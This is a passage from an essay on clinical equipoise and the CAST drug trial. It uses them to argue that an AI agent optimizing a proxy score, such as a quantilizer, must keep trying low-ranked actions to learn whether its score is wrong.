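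The philosopher Benjamin Freedman answered this objection in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) by arguing that the uncertainty needed to justify a trial is the profession's rather than the individual doctor's. Clinical equipoise exists when competent doctors honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor may then prefer one treatment and still enrol patients in a trial, because equally competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also be able to settle the disagreement.

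The cardiologists before CAST fit this description, since about half treated such patients with drugs and half didn't. Their disagreement would have let an agent either give or withhold the drugs, and it was also a reason to find out which was better. Suppose an agent, with patients' consent and ethical approval, had decided at random who received a drug and recorded who died. No fact missing from the database could have influenced that decision. With death rates like those in CAST, about 370 patients in each group would have given the agent an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

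An ordinary quantilizer would not have learned this, although it also chooses at random. If it scored treatments by how few extra heartbeats patients had, it would have ranked "no drug" low and discarded it, leaving no untreated patients for comparison. To learn whether its score is wrong, an agent has to keep trying actions that the score ranks low.

People often resist such trials even when they admit that nobody knows the answer. *The intellectual challenges and emotional consequences of equipoise* reports that only about half of trials recruit as many patients as planned, and that doctors' difficulties with equipoise can be an obstacle. According to *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials*, many doctors preferred to reason case by case, and many patients wanted their doctor to "rise above the uncertainty" and choose for them.

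Freedman's argument also depends on doctors disagreeing. If every cardiologist had prescribed the drugs in 1987, giving some patients a placebo would have looked like denying them proper care, and there would have been no untreated patients whose survival could raise doubts about the drugs.
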